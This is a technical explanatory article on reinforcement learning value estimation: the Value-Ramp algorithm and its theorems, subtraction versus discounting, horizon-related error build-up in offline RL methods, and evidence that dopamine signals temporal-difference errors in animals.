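d = max(V[s′], R(s, a)) − K − V[s]

V(s, a) ← max(0, V(s, a) + d)

The change d has the same role as the TD error. But Value-Ramp subtracts K from the next value instead of multiplying it by γ, and uses the larger of the reward and the next value instead of their sum.

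In the five-state corridor with a reward of 10 at the end and K = 1, the correct values are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. They form a straight line, 10 higher than the one that a penalty of 1 per step produces without discounting (−5 to −1). Some robot critics also train on straight-line targets like these.

Suppose state 2 starts with a value of 7, a false peak, and all the other states start at 0. When the agent steps from state 2 to state 3, it gets no reward and the next value is 0, so d = 0 − 1 − 7 = −8. This would lower the value of state 2 to −1, so the rule sets it to 0.

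| After walk | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

State 1 briefly has a value of 6 because the agent updates it before removing the peak. The second walk removes this value too. Meanwhile, value from the real reward moves back one state per walk, as in one-step TD, and reaches state 1 on the fifth walk. Unlike in TD, each value is correct as soon as it arrives. With a learning rate of 0.5, TD's first value for state 1 was only 3% of the correct one.

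Value-Ramp is this quick because the old value cancels out. When the agent takes its highest-valued action, V(s, a) equals V[s], so the new value is max(V[s′], R) − K, or 0 if that is negative. This is equivalent to a learning rate of 1. TD with a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the false 7 to 3.5 on the first walk and 1.75 on the second.

The subtraction matters most when false values are updated from each other. Suppose the agent moves back and forth between two states that are both worth 7, with no reward in either. The first update gives 7 − 1 = 6, the second gives 6 − 1 = 5, and after eight updates both values are 0. With discounting at γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the most recently updated value would still be 3.0 after eight updates. Without discounting or a cost per step, both values would stay at 7.

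The rule is less precise for actions other than the agent's first choice, because d always compares the outcome with V[s], the value of the best action. Suppose a state is already worth 7 and the agent tries a new action that leads to a state worth 8. The new action is as good as the old one, but d = 8 − 1 − 7 = 0, so its value stays at 0. An agent therefore usually learns only one good action per state. The values of the other actions do not reflect how good those actions are, so they cannot be used to calculate advantages.

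### Why an exploring agent finds the best values

The first theorem in *Learning with Value-Ramp* covers tasks that are deterministic, meaning an action in a given state always has the same result, and connected, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. Any fixed probability of a random action is enough, however small.

Under these conditions, all state values eventually become optimal, and after that the action values stop changing too. The optimal value of a state is the best trade-off between the size of a reward and its distance:

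V[s] = max(R − nK)

Here n is the number of actions the agent needs to collect a reward R, and the maximum covers every reward it can reach. If all of them are too far away, the value is 0. The theorem holds for any K and any starting values.

The proof first shows that all violations disappear. Removing a false peak can turn the value before it into a new violation, but the new one is at least K lower, like the 6 that the false 7 left in state 1. The highest violation therefore never rises, and it can't stay the same forever because the agent keeps returning to every action. Since it is a whole number, it can fall only finitely many times before it reaches 0.

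From then on, no value is too high, and state values can only rise. Among the states whose values are still too low, the one with the highest optimal value has a best action that either collects a reward directly or leads to a state with an even higher optimal value. That next state's value must already be correct. Each time the agent takes this action, the action's value goes up, and eventually the state's value rises with it, so no state's value can stay too low forever.

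Once the values are optimal, an agent that always takes its highest-valued action follows a best path from every state. If all rewards have the same size M, and M is larger than K times the number of states, this is a shortest path to a reward. A smaller reward might not affect every state, because it raises values only at states fewer than M/K actions away. For example, with K = 1, a reward of 10 raises values at states up to nine actions away.

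Long ramps need little memory. A 32-bit whole number can represent about four billion steps, with the values of neighbouring states still differing by 1. Under discounting at γ = 0.99, the values of neighbouring states 1,000 steps from a reward of 1 differ by only about 0.0000004. But the theorem does not cover how long the agent needs to build the ramp.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche illustrated the theorem on three small grid maps with walls. The agent could move in four directions or take a "finish" action, which gave a reward on a goal cell and sent the agent back to the start. It chose its actions at random. On each map, the values spread out from the goals and visibly settled, even on the two that started with random values. On a map with a spiral wall, some cells settled at 0 because every reward was too far away.

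### Random outcomes and loops without reward

If the result of an action is partly random, the values may never settle. In one example, K = 1 and state 3 offers a reward of 4. State 3 is therefore worth 3, and state 2, which leads to it, is worth 2. An action in state 1 sometimes leads to state 2 and sometimes to state 3. The action's value becomes 1 each time it leads to state 2 and 2 each time it leads to state 3, so it keeps switching. A rule that averaged over many steps would settle near 1.5 if both outcomes were equally likely.

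For random tasks, Ameloot and Van den Bussche therefore proved a weaker result. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the agent eventually stops returning to states without collecting a reward on the way. The agent must be greedy, meaning it always takes the highest-valued action and breaks ties at random. An exploring agent would not satisfy the theorem, because a random action can always send it around another loop without reward.

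The task must meet three conditions:

- All rewards have the same size M, which is larger than K times the number of states, and all starting values are below M.
- The task is "reducible", which means that the start states belong to a stack of layers around the reward. The bottom layer contains the states where the agent can collect a reward immediately. Each further layer adds the states that have an action whose every possible result lies in the layers below. From any state outside the stack, the agent must also be able to get back to every start state without passing through the stack on the way.
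- The task is "restartable", which means that after each reward the agent continues from a start state, and every start state is possible.

The theorem also assumes that any outcome that stays possible keeps happening from time to time.

The proof follows a reliable region that grows outward from the reward. The region begins with states where the agent prefers only rewarded actions and the value is correctly M − K. Another state joins when all its preferred actions lead only to states in the region and its value is K below the lowest value that can follow.

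Outside the region, false values fall when the agent acts on them. Once a state's value reaches 0, all its actions are tied, so the agent chooses at random and may take one that leads toward the reward. The proof constructs a sequence of moves that adds a state to the region without removing any. Because this sequence is always possible, it must eventually happen.

Once the region includes all the start states and the agent is inside it, the agent can no longer leave. Every unrewarded step leads to a state that had a higher value when the region was completed. The agent cannot return to a state by moving only to higher values, so every loop must include a reward.

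The paths need not be the shortest. Suppose a greedy agent first finds a nine-step route from some state, and that route has a positive value. An untried action that leads to a three-step route may have a value of 0, in which case the agent won't try it.

The random grid simulation added two kinds of cell. In a "swamp" cell, any action could send the agent back to a start cell, move it one cell in a random direction or leave it where it was. A "jump" cell multiplied a move by two or four, so the agent could cross a wall. In one simulation, a greedy agent eventually stopped making loops without reward, but it kept switching between routes because the jumps varied. Ameloot and Van den Bussche suspect that random tasks could be very slow to learn, since the agent has to wait for rare sequences of events. They suggest describing states in enough detail to make the task nearly deterministic.

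### When the conditions fail

A trap shows why the agent needs a way back to the start. Action b in state 1 leads straight to state 3, which has a reward of 4. Action a leads to state 2, where the agent may stay for any number of steps before moving to state 3. With K = 1 and all values at 0, suppose the agent takes action a three times before trying b. State 3 is then worth 3, state 2 is worth 2 and action a is worth 1. Action b is still worth 0, so a greedy agent never takes it.

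The value of state 2 falls while the agent is stuck there, but the move to state 3 restores it to 2. The agent's next visit therefore starts with state 2 worth 2, whether the average wait is two steps or two hundred. If state 2 could also lead back to state 1, the agent could learn to avoid state 2. A long wait would reduce the values of both actions in state 2 to 0 before the agent returned to state 1. Its next step into state 2 would then reduce the value of action a in state 1 to 0 as well. If the agent went back to state 1 again before it found the exit to state 3, actions a and b would be tied, and it might try b.

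Small rewards can also leave the agent going in circles. In another example with K = 1, state 3 offers an immediate reward of 2 or a step to state 4, where the reward is 4. If a greedy agent takes the immediate reward first, that action is worth 1 and the agent repeats it on every visit. State 2, the state before, then gets a value of 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent keeps acting at random there and may circle many times. If the agent had taken the step to state 4 twice before trying the immediate reward, the step would be worth 2, and state 2 would have a value of 1 to guide the agent forward.

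Moving the agent during learning can also distort the ramp. In the corridor with values 5 to 9, if an observer puts the agent in state 1 as it leaves state 4, the value of state 4 drops from 8 to 5 − 1 = 4. On the next walk, the agent lowers the value of state 3 to 3 before it restores state 4 to 8. The error then moves to state 2, then to state 1, and disappears on the fourth walk. If the observer instead carries the agent from state 1 to state 5, state 1 gets a value of 8 and becomes a false peak beside state 2, which is worth 6. The next ordinary step from state 1 removes this peak.

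### Subtraction compared with discounting

Value-Ramp and discounting both reduce the value of a distant reward, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 10 with its second action or a reward of 14 with its seventh. Under Value-Ramp with K = 1, the nearer reward is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and the farther one 14 − 7 = 7, so the agent chooses the nearer one. Under discounting with γ = 0.95, the nearer reward is worth 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and the farther one 14 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 10.3, so the agent chooses the farther one.

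| Rewards (near, far) | Value-Ramp, K = 1 (near, far) | Discounting, γ = 0.95 (near, far) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | **8**, 7 | 9.5, **10.3** |
| Both doubled: 20, 28 | 18, **21** | 19.0, **20.6** |
| 10 added to both: 20, 24 | **18**, 17 | **19.0**, 17.6 |

The bold figure in each pair marks the agent's choice. Doubling both rewards changes the choice under Value-Ramp, because it has the same effect as halving K. It makes no difference under discounting, which depends only on the ratio of the rewards. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes the choice under discounting but not under Value-Ramp. A designer who uses Value-Ramp must therefore still set a parameter, since the size of the rewards relative to K determines how far the agent will go for the larger reward.

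*Learning with Value-Ramp* leaves the exact relationship to discounting as an open question. A short derivation, which does not come from that paper, answers it for tasks where only the best single reward counts. If the agent needs n actions to collect a reward R, the discounted value of the best reward is

V = max(γⁿR)

This applies one more factor of γ than the table does, but to every reward, so the choice is the same. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

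ln V = max(ln R − n ln(1/γ))

This is Value-Ramp's formula for the optimal value, with ln R as the reward and K = ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.95, K is 0.051. The reward of 10 then has a value of 2.303 − 2 × 0.051 = 2.20, and the reward of 14 has a value of 2.639 − 7 × 0.051 = 2.28, so the agent chooses the larger reward, as it does under discounting. Doubling both rewards adds 0.69 to each logarithm, so the agent's choice stays the same. The match is exact only if fractions are allowed and no value reaches the lower limit of 0.

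Value-Ramp can choose badly when rewards accumulate, because it counts only the best single reward. Suppose one route gives a reward of 3 on each of the next three steps, and another gives 5 on the first step and nothing afterwards. The first route has the higher return, by 9 to 5 without discounting and 8.1 to 5 with γ = 0.9. But with K = 1, Value-Ramp gives the first route a value of 2 and the second a value of 4. The algorithm therefore suits tasks where the agent has to reach something.

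Value-Ramp also has no negative rewards. The lowest possible value is 0, so on Jensen's grid, where the agent loses 100 points for falling off the cliff, a step over the edge could not have a lower value than a harmless step that leads nowhere. Ameloot and Van den Bussche suggest a second ramp of values that rise toward danger, which the agent would try to keep low, but they did not develop it. Value-Ramp also does not average over chance outcomes, as the trap shows. The rule removes false peaks in the estimates, but it cannot remove a peak that the designer has created by giving extra reward for progress, because it lets a reward sustain a peak.

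The experiments use only small grids. They illustrate the theorems but do not compare Value-Ramp with Q-learning or any other method, so they give no evidence about how fast it learns or how it would work with a neural network instead of a table.

### Potential fields without false minima

Roboticists had already encountered this problem with potential fields. A potential field gives each position of the robot a number, the potential, which is low at the goal and high near obstacles. The robot moves toward lower potential. If the potential has a local minimum away from the goal, the robot gets stuck there, just as an agent that seeks high values gets stuck at a false peak.

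Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, describe such failures as well known and frequent. They propose a navigation function, a potential between 0 and 1 with exactly one minimum, at the goal. It reaches its maximum at the obstacle boundaries, and its slope stays bounded, so the motors never need unlimited force. Any other points where the potential is level must be isolated, such as the top of a mountain pass. A robot that follows this potential reaches the goal without a collision from almost every starting point. From the remaining points, the downhill path ends exactly on such a pass, and no smooth controller of this kind can eliminate all of these exceptions.

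Rimon and Koditschek build the function by solving the problem in a simple model world with round obstacles and then deforming the model to fit the real one. They also extend the method to sharp-cornered obstacles made of overlapping star-shaped pieces. The designer must know the exact shape of every obstacle in advance, an assumption they call "obviously unrealistic". Value-Ramp needs no map, but the agent has to visit the false peaks to remove them.

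*Path Planning Using Laplace's Equation* (Connolly, Burns and Weiss, 1990) avoids local minima in another way. On a grid, Laplace's equation makes the potential of each free cell the average of its neighbours' potentials. The designer can fix the obstacles at 1 and the goal at 0. Because a free cell's potential is the average of its neighbours', it can't be lower than all of them, so the only minimum is at the goal.

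The wandering agent's values satisfy the same equation. Each value is the probability that the agent leaves the corridor on the right, while the robot's potential is the probability that a random walker hits an obstacle before reaching the goal.

A potential without false minima can still be too flat to follow. This happens in a long passage, one cell wide, that leads away from the goal between walls at potential 1. Each cell's potential is the average of two walls and two neighbouring cells, so the gap between its potential and 1 shrinks by a factor of about 3.7 with every further cell. Twenty cells in, the gap is less than four trillionths, and the robot would need extremely precise arithmetic to tell which way is downhill. A Value-Ramp agent with a large enough reward would find a difference of K between neighbouring cells at any distance.

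## Reaching goals thousands of steps away: errors that build up on the way back

Value-Ramp stores its values in a table, which is no use to a walking robot because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Its critic is usually a neural network, which calculates the values of all states from one shared set of parameters. Each backup through the network can leave a small error, and if the reward is thousands of steps away, these errors may add up until the values are useless.

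### How small errors add up

In a table, a backup changes one entry, and enough repetitions can bring that entry to its target. Training a network on one state also shifts the values of other states, so the network ends up only near its targets. If its estimate for the next state is 0.1 too high, most of that error passes to the state before, even if the network fits the target perfectly.

The TD errors along a path limit how large the total can get. Take a fixed path that starts in state s₀, and add up its TD errors, each discounted by its distance from s₀. Every estimate after the first appears once as the value of the next state and once, with a minus sign, as the value of the current state, so these estimates cancel. What remains is the actual return minus the estimate at s₀:

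correct V(s₀) − estimated V(s₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …

If no TD error is larger than ε, the estimate at s₀ is wrong by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, TD errors of size at most ε add up to a value error of at most Hε over H steps. At γ = 0.999, TD errors of 0.001 can add up to a value error of 1, as large as a final reward of 1. In a random environment, the same limit applies if ε is the largest average TD error in any state.

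The total error reaches the limit only if all the errors have the same sign. If they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most would cancel, and the total over 1,024 undiscounted steps would typically be around 32ε.

Q-learning makes this cancellation less likely because its target uses the highest estimated action value in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is +0.1 in three cases out of four, so the target is on average 0.05 too high. With ten actions, it is on average almost 0.1 too high. An excess of 0.05 per backup would add up to about 51 over 1,024 undiscounted steps.

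*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that estimation errors of any kind can cause this upward bias. Its remedy, Double DQN, picks the best action with one network and takes that action's value from another. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average excess in the example would be 0. But the second network is an older copy of the first, so their errors are similar. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as a partial remedy.

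### A billion steps of data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve the problem in offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't try an action to find out whether it has overestimated that action's value.

The experiments used four simulated robot tasks. In one, a humanoid robot had to cross a giant maze. In another, a robot arm had to move eight cubes to given positions. The other two were "Lights Out" puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where each press also switches the neighbouring lights. The agent had to learn to reach any goal it was given from recordings of robots doing random things, such as pressing buttons in an arbitrary order. Each recording was 1,000 steps long, or 4,000 in the maze.

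The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps. To rule out other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images. They also checked that standard methods could learn easier versions, with two cubes or 16 buttons, from the same kind of recordings. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all the full tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes.

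They then trained one of these methods, SAC+BC, with n-step targets, using n = 25 or 50. SAC+BC combines TD learning with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. They tuned this penalty separately for each version but kept the network the same.

They also tried splitting the policy into two parts, one that chooses a subgoal n steps ahead and one that chooses the actions to reach it. In "hierarchical imitation", both parts only copy the recordings. Their method, SHARSA, adds an n-step critic that picks the best of 32 proposed subgoals.

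| Success with a billion steps of data | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |

The maze results are from after 1 million training updates, and the others are from the end of training, at about 5 million.

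Longer backups made a large difference in three of the four tasks, but on the puzzles they needed a lot of data. With 1 million recorded steps, the n-step version never solved either puzzle, while the one-step version solved them 17% and 9% of the time. On the cubes, longer backups alone didn't help. Park and colleagues argue that the policy has its own horizon problem, because even with perfect values, a network must still learn which action suits each distant goal, a task that subgoals make easier.

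They tried nine other fixes on SAC+BC, including networks with up to 35 times as many parameters, lower learning rates and five times as much training. Some helped in the maze, but none worked as well across the tasks as reducing the horizon. They conclude that the horizon is the main reason offline reinforcement learning scales poorly. They also acknowledge that no method mastered all four tasks and that more data sometimes made results worse. For example, SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion.

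### The combination lock

The robot tasks are difficult in many ways, so Park and colleagues also built a task where they could vary only the length. Their "combination lock" is a corridor of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The right action is picked at random for each state, so the network has to memorise all of them.

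One DQN agent used one-step backups and another used 64-step backups, both with double Q-learning. As the corridor got longer, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster. Both agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the correct ones, and this gap grew with distance from the goal. This is what the formula predicts if similar TD errors add up over 64 times as many backups. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

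However, the success rates may make the 64-step agent look better than it is. Its data consisted of runs of 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. In the first state, a single wrong action makes the path only one step longer, so the correct values of the two actions differ by 1. The 64-step target attributes the effect of all 64 wrong actions to the first one, which widens the gap to 64 and makes the right action easier to identify. The wider gap can't explain why the agent's values were more accurate, so the value errors are better evidence than the success rates.

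### Longer backups and chunks of actions

The widened gap is an example of off-policy bias. The rewards in an n-step target depend on the actions of the policy that generated the data, but the agent may be learning a different policy (*Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The bias is usually harmful. Suppose a recorded agent in state 3 of the discounted corridor steps right, then left, then right again. The correct value of the first step is 0.81, which matches the one-step target, 0.9 × 0.9. The three-step target is 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.656, which is too low because it includes the discount from the detour's two extra steps. More recordings with the same detour would not correct this. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their n-step methods assume near-optimal behaviour within each short segment.

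*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) avoids the problem by having the critic value a whole sequence of n actions, called a chunk. The critic then correctly values the chunk "right, left, right" at 0.656 and "right, right, right" at 0.81. The paper proves that the n-step target is unbiased for such a critic if the value estimate at the end of the chunk is unbiased. In the version that *Adaptive Q-Chunking* describes, the agent draws several chunks from a model of the recorded behaviour and carries out the one with the highest value.

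Chunks cause a different error if the recorded agent reacted to events partway through. Suppose an object slips left or right at random, and the recorded robot always moves its hand to the correct side. Every recording of "grip, move left" ends in success, so the critic gives that chunk a value of 1. But a robot that commits to the chunk in advance succeeds only half the time.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses this bias and identifies when chunks are still better than n-step returns. It also lets the critic and the policy use different chunk sizes. Both sizes stay fixed during a task, although the best size may vary from state to state.

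### Joining two half-paths

Chunks and n-step returns shorten the chain of backups by a factor of n. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, shorten it much further with a method called divide and conquer. It is for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal state g in as few steps as possible. If actions have certain results and the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival, the best possible value is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest route. A route through an intermediate state w can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

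V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route. The algorithm therefore uses the product of the estimates for two shorter routes as the target for the estimate of a longer one.

At γ = 0.9, the value of a goal one step away is 0.9. The first round of updates gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for goals two steps away, and the second gives 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.656 for goals four steps away. The distance doubles each round and reaches 1,024 steps after ten.

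Choosing the w with the highest product would favour overestimates, just as choosing the highest action value does. Transitive RL therefore considers only states that the recorded agent passed through between s and g. It also replaces the maximum with a lopsided average, in which an estimate below its target counts more than one above it. It gives more weight to short segments because the longer estimates depend on them.

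With a billion recorded steps, Transitive RL solved the 20-button puzzle in 97% of attempts, compared with 47% for Monte Carlo and 19% for one-step TD. With 24 buttons, the rates were 51%, 37% and 13%. In the giant maze, Transitive RL and Monte Carlo both reached 79%, while one-step TD reached only 3%. Monte Carlo doesn't update its estimates from other estimates, so its success in the maze supports the view that accumulated errors limit TD. But n-step TD did as well as Transitive RL once the researchers had tuned n for each task, so Transitive RL's practical advantage was that it didn't need this tuning.

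### Why a shorter chain may not mean a smaller error

Suppose the agent estimates its distance from the goal, and each new estimate adds an error of at most ε steps. Over 1,024 steps, one-step backups can accumulate an error of 1,024ε, and 32-step backups 32ε. Halving the distance repeatedly takes only ten rounds, but each estimate includes the errors of both its halves as well as its own. If distances of one step are exact, the largest possible error is ε at two steps, 2ε + ε = 3ε at four steps, 7ε at eight steps and 1,023ε at 1,024 steps, which is almost as large as with one-step backups.

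The comparison changes if the errors are proportional to distance. The last column of the table shows the case where each new estimate adds an error of up to 1% of the distance it covers.

| Backups over 1,024 steps | Longest chain | Largest error, ε per estimate | Largest error, 1% per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 1,024 | 1,024ε | 5,248 steps |
| 32 steps at a time | 32 | 32ε | 169 steps |
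| Halving | 10 | 1,023ε | 102 steps |

These calculations are illustrative and don't come from the papers. They assume that backups are equally accurate for all three methods, which is unlikely. A 32-step target has more variance than a one-step target and includes more of the recorded agent's detours, so each backup may have a larger error.

### Objections and tests in 2026

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) argue that learning from short segments can make it impossible to find the best policy, even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point each time, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. An agent that counts only the rewards within each segment never learns about the penalty and always chooses the greedy action.

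They include n-step returns among the methods at risk, but their proof assumes that no information comes from beyond the segment. In an n-step backup, the value estimate at the end of the segment can carry the penalty back, as long as the state shows whether the agent has been greedy. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to methods that ignore everything after the segment than to the n-step methods in the robot experiments.

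Transitive RL's product rule works only for reaching a goal. If rewards add up along the way, the value no longer depends only on distance. Chunks and n-step returns can already handle tasks with such rewards, but Park, Oberai and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can.

The product rule also assumes that an action's result is certain, and it can overestimate values when it isn't. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action takes the agent to place A or place B with equal probability, and the goal is one step from A but ten steps from B. At γ = 0.99, the correct value before the action is ½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938. The product rule treats the recorded move to A as something the agent can choose, so it gives 0.99² = 0.980. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the rule settles on the value of the luckiest route in the data, and that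 more data does not correct the error. Transitive RL also never updates the value of a state for a goal if no single recording connects the two.

They solve this by bringing back the one-step TD target, which averages over A and B and doesn't need an intermediate state. If a recording connects the state and the goal, their algorithm uses the larger of the TD target and the product. Otherwise it uses the TD target alone. It also corrects for the fact that goals near a lucky outcome come more often from recordings in which the agent was lucky.

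| Average success | Transitive RL | GTRL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mazes with random teleporters | 32.5% | 42.2% |
| 5 tasks that require joining short recordings | 9.8% | 35.2% |
| 10 standard tasks without randomness | 55.2% | 72.7% |

GTRL had the highest average in each group, although other methods did better on some individual tasks. But where no recording connects a state to a goal, value has to travel one step at a time, and errors can still build up. The 19 tasks don't include the giant maze or the two large puzzles, so they don't show how well GTRL works over the longest horizons.

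## Mice approaching a reward: dopamine ramps and signals that move earlier

Researchers can record a signal in a mouse's brain that may be a TD error, and so test whether animals learn values in the same way as these algorithms. When a mouse learns to expect water after a certain smell, value has to travel back only a few seconds, compared with thousands of steps in the robot tasks.

That signal is dopamine, a chemical that midbrain neurons release in other parts of the brain. One of its main targets is the striatum, a region involved in learning and movement. In recordings from monkeys in the 1990s, dopamine neurons fired a burst when the animal got an unexpected reward. Once the animal had learned that a cue preceded the reward, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the reward. Their firing also drops when an expected reward fails to come. A TD error would behave the same way, and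 many neuroscientists have concluded that dopamine signals it. Jensen adds that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons can drive learning, as a teaching signal should. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that in a later task with several steps, monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the calculated TD error through the sequence.

### What should happen between cue and reward

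The hypothesis also predicts how the response moves from the reward to the cue. Suppose a cue marks the entrance to the five-state corridor and comes at a moment the agent can't predict, after a waiting period with a value of 0. The table shows the TD errors under one-step TD, again with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Walk | At the cue | Leaving state 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 (reward) |
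|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.18 | **0.30** | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 9 | **0.21** | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Fully learned | **0.59** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest error, in bold, moves backward through the corridor, as value does. It then stays at the cue, because nothing earlier predicts the cue.

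Monte Carlo learning would not produce this movement. All five values rise in proportion, so each is always 0.9 times the next, and the errors inside the corridor are always 0. The error shrinks at the reward and grows at the cue. A dopamine response at the cue after training therefore fits both methods, and only responses between the cue and the reward during training can distinguish them.

### The search for a gradual shift

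For years, researchers looked for this movement and didn't find it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* (2017) found that the response to an expected reward shrank within one session, while the response to the smell that predicted it took weeks to grow. In simple TD models, the two responses change together.

*A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses…* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022) then reported the shift in both dopamine neuron activity and dopamine release. The details below come from the preprint, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020).

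Seven untrained mice smelled an odour for one second, waited two more seconds and then got a drop of water. Amo and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum with a fluorescent sensor and identified when it peaked before the water arrived on each trial. In all seven mice, this peak moved earlier during learning, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. At that rate, the peak would take about 750 trials to move the full three seconds.

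They also tested mice that had already trained for at least 12 days. An odour previously followed by nothing, or by a puff of air to the eye, was now followed by water. The peak again moved earlier, this time faster. Licking could not explain the shift, because the first lick came on average 0.4 seconds after the dopamine peak and did not move steadily earlier.

Amo and colleagues suggest several reasons why previous experiments missed the shift:

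- Most recordings came from animals that had already finished learning.
- In their own earlier work, the delay before the reward was too short for a slow sensor.
- In trained mice, a new odour often causes a burst of dopamine straight away because it resembles a familiar one, and this burst can hide the smaller peak that moves.
- Experienced animals may also learn differently, for example with a high λ, which brings value to the cue almost at once.

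The slow sensor may also have made the shift easier to see. In simulations, it added up small errors from neighbouring moments, which made a moving peak clearer. It did not create a false shift in simulated Monte Carlo learning, which has none. But the sensor measures many neurons together, so the results do not show whether each neuron's response shifts.

The evidence in people is less direct. Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while 73 adults learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to bring the message "Correct". The chances were 80% and 20% for one pair of symbols and 70% and 30% for another. Good news normally produces a brief positive deflection in the EEG, the reward positivity, which many researchers interpret as a sign of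 a positive prediction error. This deflection appeared at the feedback in the first 120 trials, but by the last 120 it appeared when the symbols came up instead. The change was larger in people who learned quickly.

The link with learning speed counts against the idea that the deflection marks any important event. Some researchers think it does, because an earlier experiment also found it after unexpected physical punishment. However, Gao and colleagues compared only the cue and the feedback, and Monte Carlo learning would produce the same change. In the model they fitted to people's choices, the error is the reward minus the value of the chosen symbol, and the value of a next state isn't included. Their study therefore supports a transfer from feedback to cue, but not the gradual movement that Amo and colleagues found in mice.

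### Why dopamine ramps are a puzzle

Once value has reached the cue, a trained animal has nothing more to learn on the way to the reward. In the corridor, the step from state 1 to state 2 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0. The errors on all later steps are also 0, although value rises from 0.656 to 1. If dopamine encodes the TD error, it should stay at its baseline between cue and reward.

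Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013), in *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, found instead that dopamine in the striatum usually rose gradually as rats ran through mazes toward a reward. The size of this ramp depended on how far away and how large the reward was. Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of State Uncertainty in the Dynamics of Dopamine* that the ramps persisted after extensive training.

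Dopamine might simply signal value, which rises toward the reward. *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) argues that dopamine conveys motivational value and promotes movement within fractions of a second. In this account, receptors on the dopamine fibres control its release locally, independently of how fast the neurons fire. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) found that dopamine ramped in proportion to the value of each place as rats searched a changing maze for rewards. New values spread along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning, and also to the rest of the maze, as if the rats had worked them out from an internal map.

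Alternatively, dopamine may signal the TD error, but with values that curve more sharply than an exponential, as Gershman proposed in 2014. If the animal's values in the corridor are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, the errors on the first four steps are 0.10, 0.16, 0.22 and 0.26, which also form a ramp.

### Teleporting a mouse

Value and its TD error can both ramp, so *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which the two should differ. Mice moved along a virtual-reality track toward a reward. On some trials the researchers changed the speed of the scene, paused it or teleported the mouse forward. The table gives the predictions for value and for TD error, using the sharply curved values above.

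| Event | If dopamine reports value | If dopamine reports TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from state 2 to state 4 | Rises from 0.16 to 0.64 and stays high | Spikes to 0.42, then drops to 0.26 on the next step |
| Pause in state 3 | Stays at 0.36 | Falls from 0.16 to −0.04 |
| Double speed from state 3 | Starts from 0.36, as at normal speed | 0.54 instead of 0.22 |

The corridor numbers are only an illustration, but the real experiment relied on the same contrasts. Dopamine changed as the TD error should, not as value should. Ramps appeared even when the mice didn't have to run, so they are not just a by-product of running. They also appeared in the firing of dopamine neurons, so local control in the striatum is probably not their only cause.

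### Why learning might leave an error behind

If dopamine signals a prediction error, however, learning should remove that error. With values stored in a table, each positive error would raise the value of the preceding state until the values rose exponentially toward the reward and the dopamine ramp disappeared.
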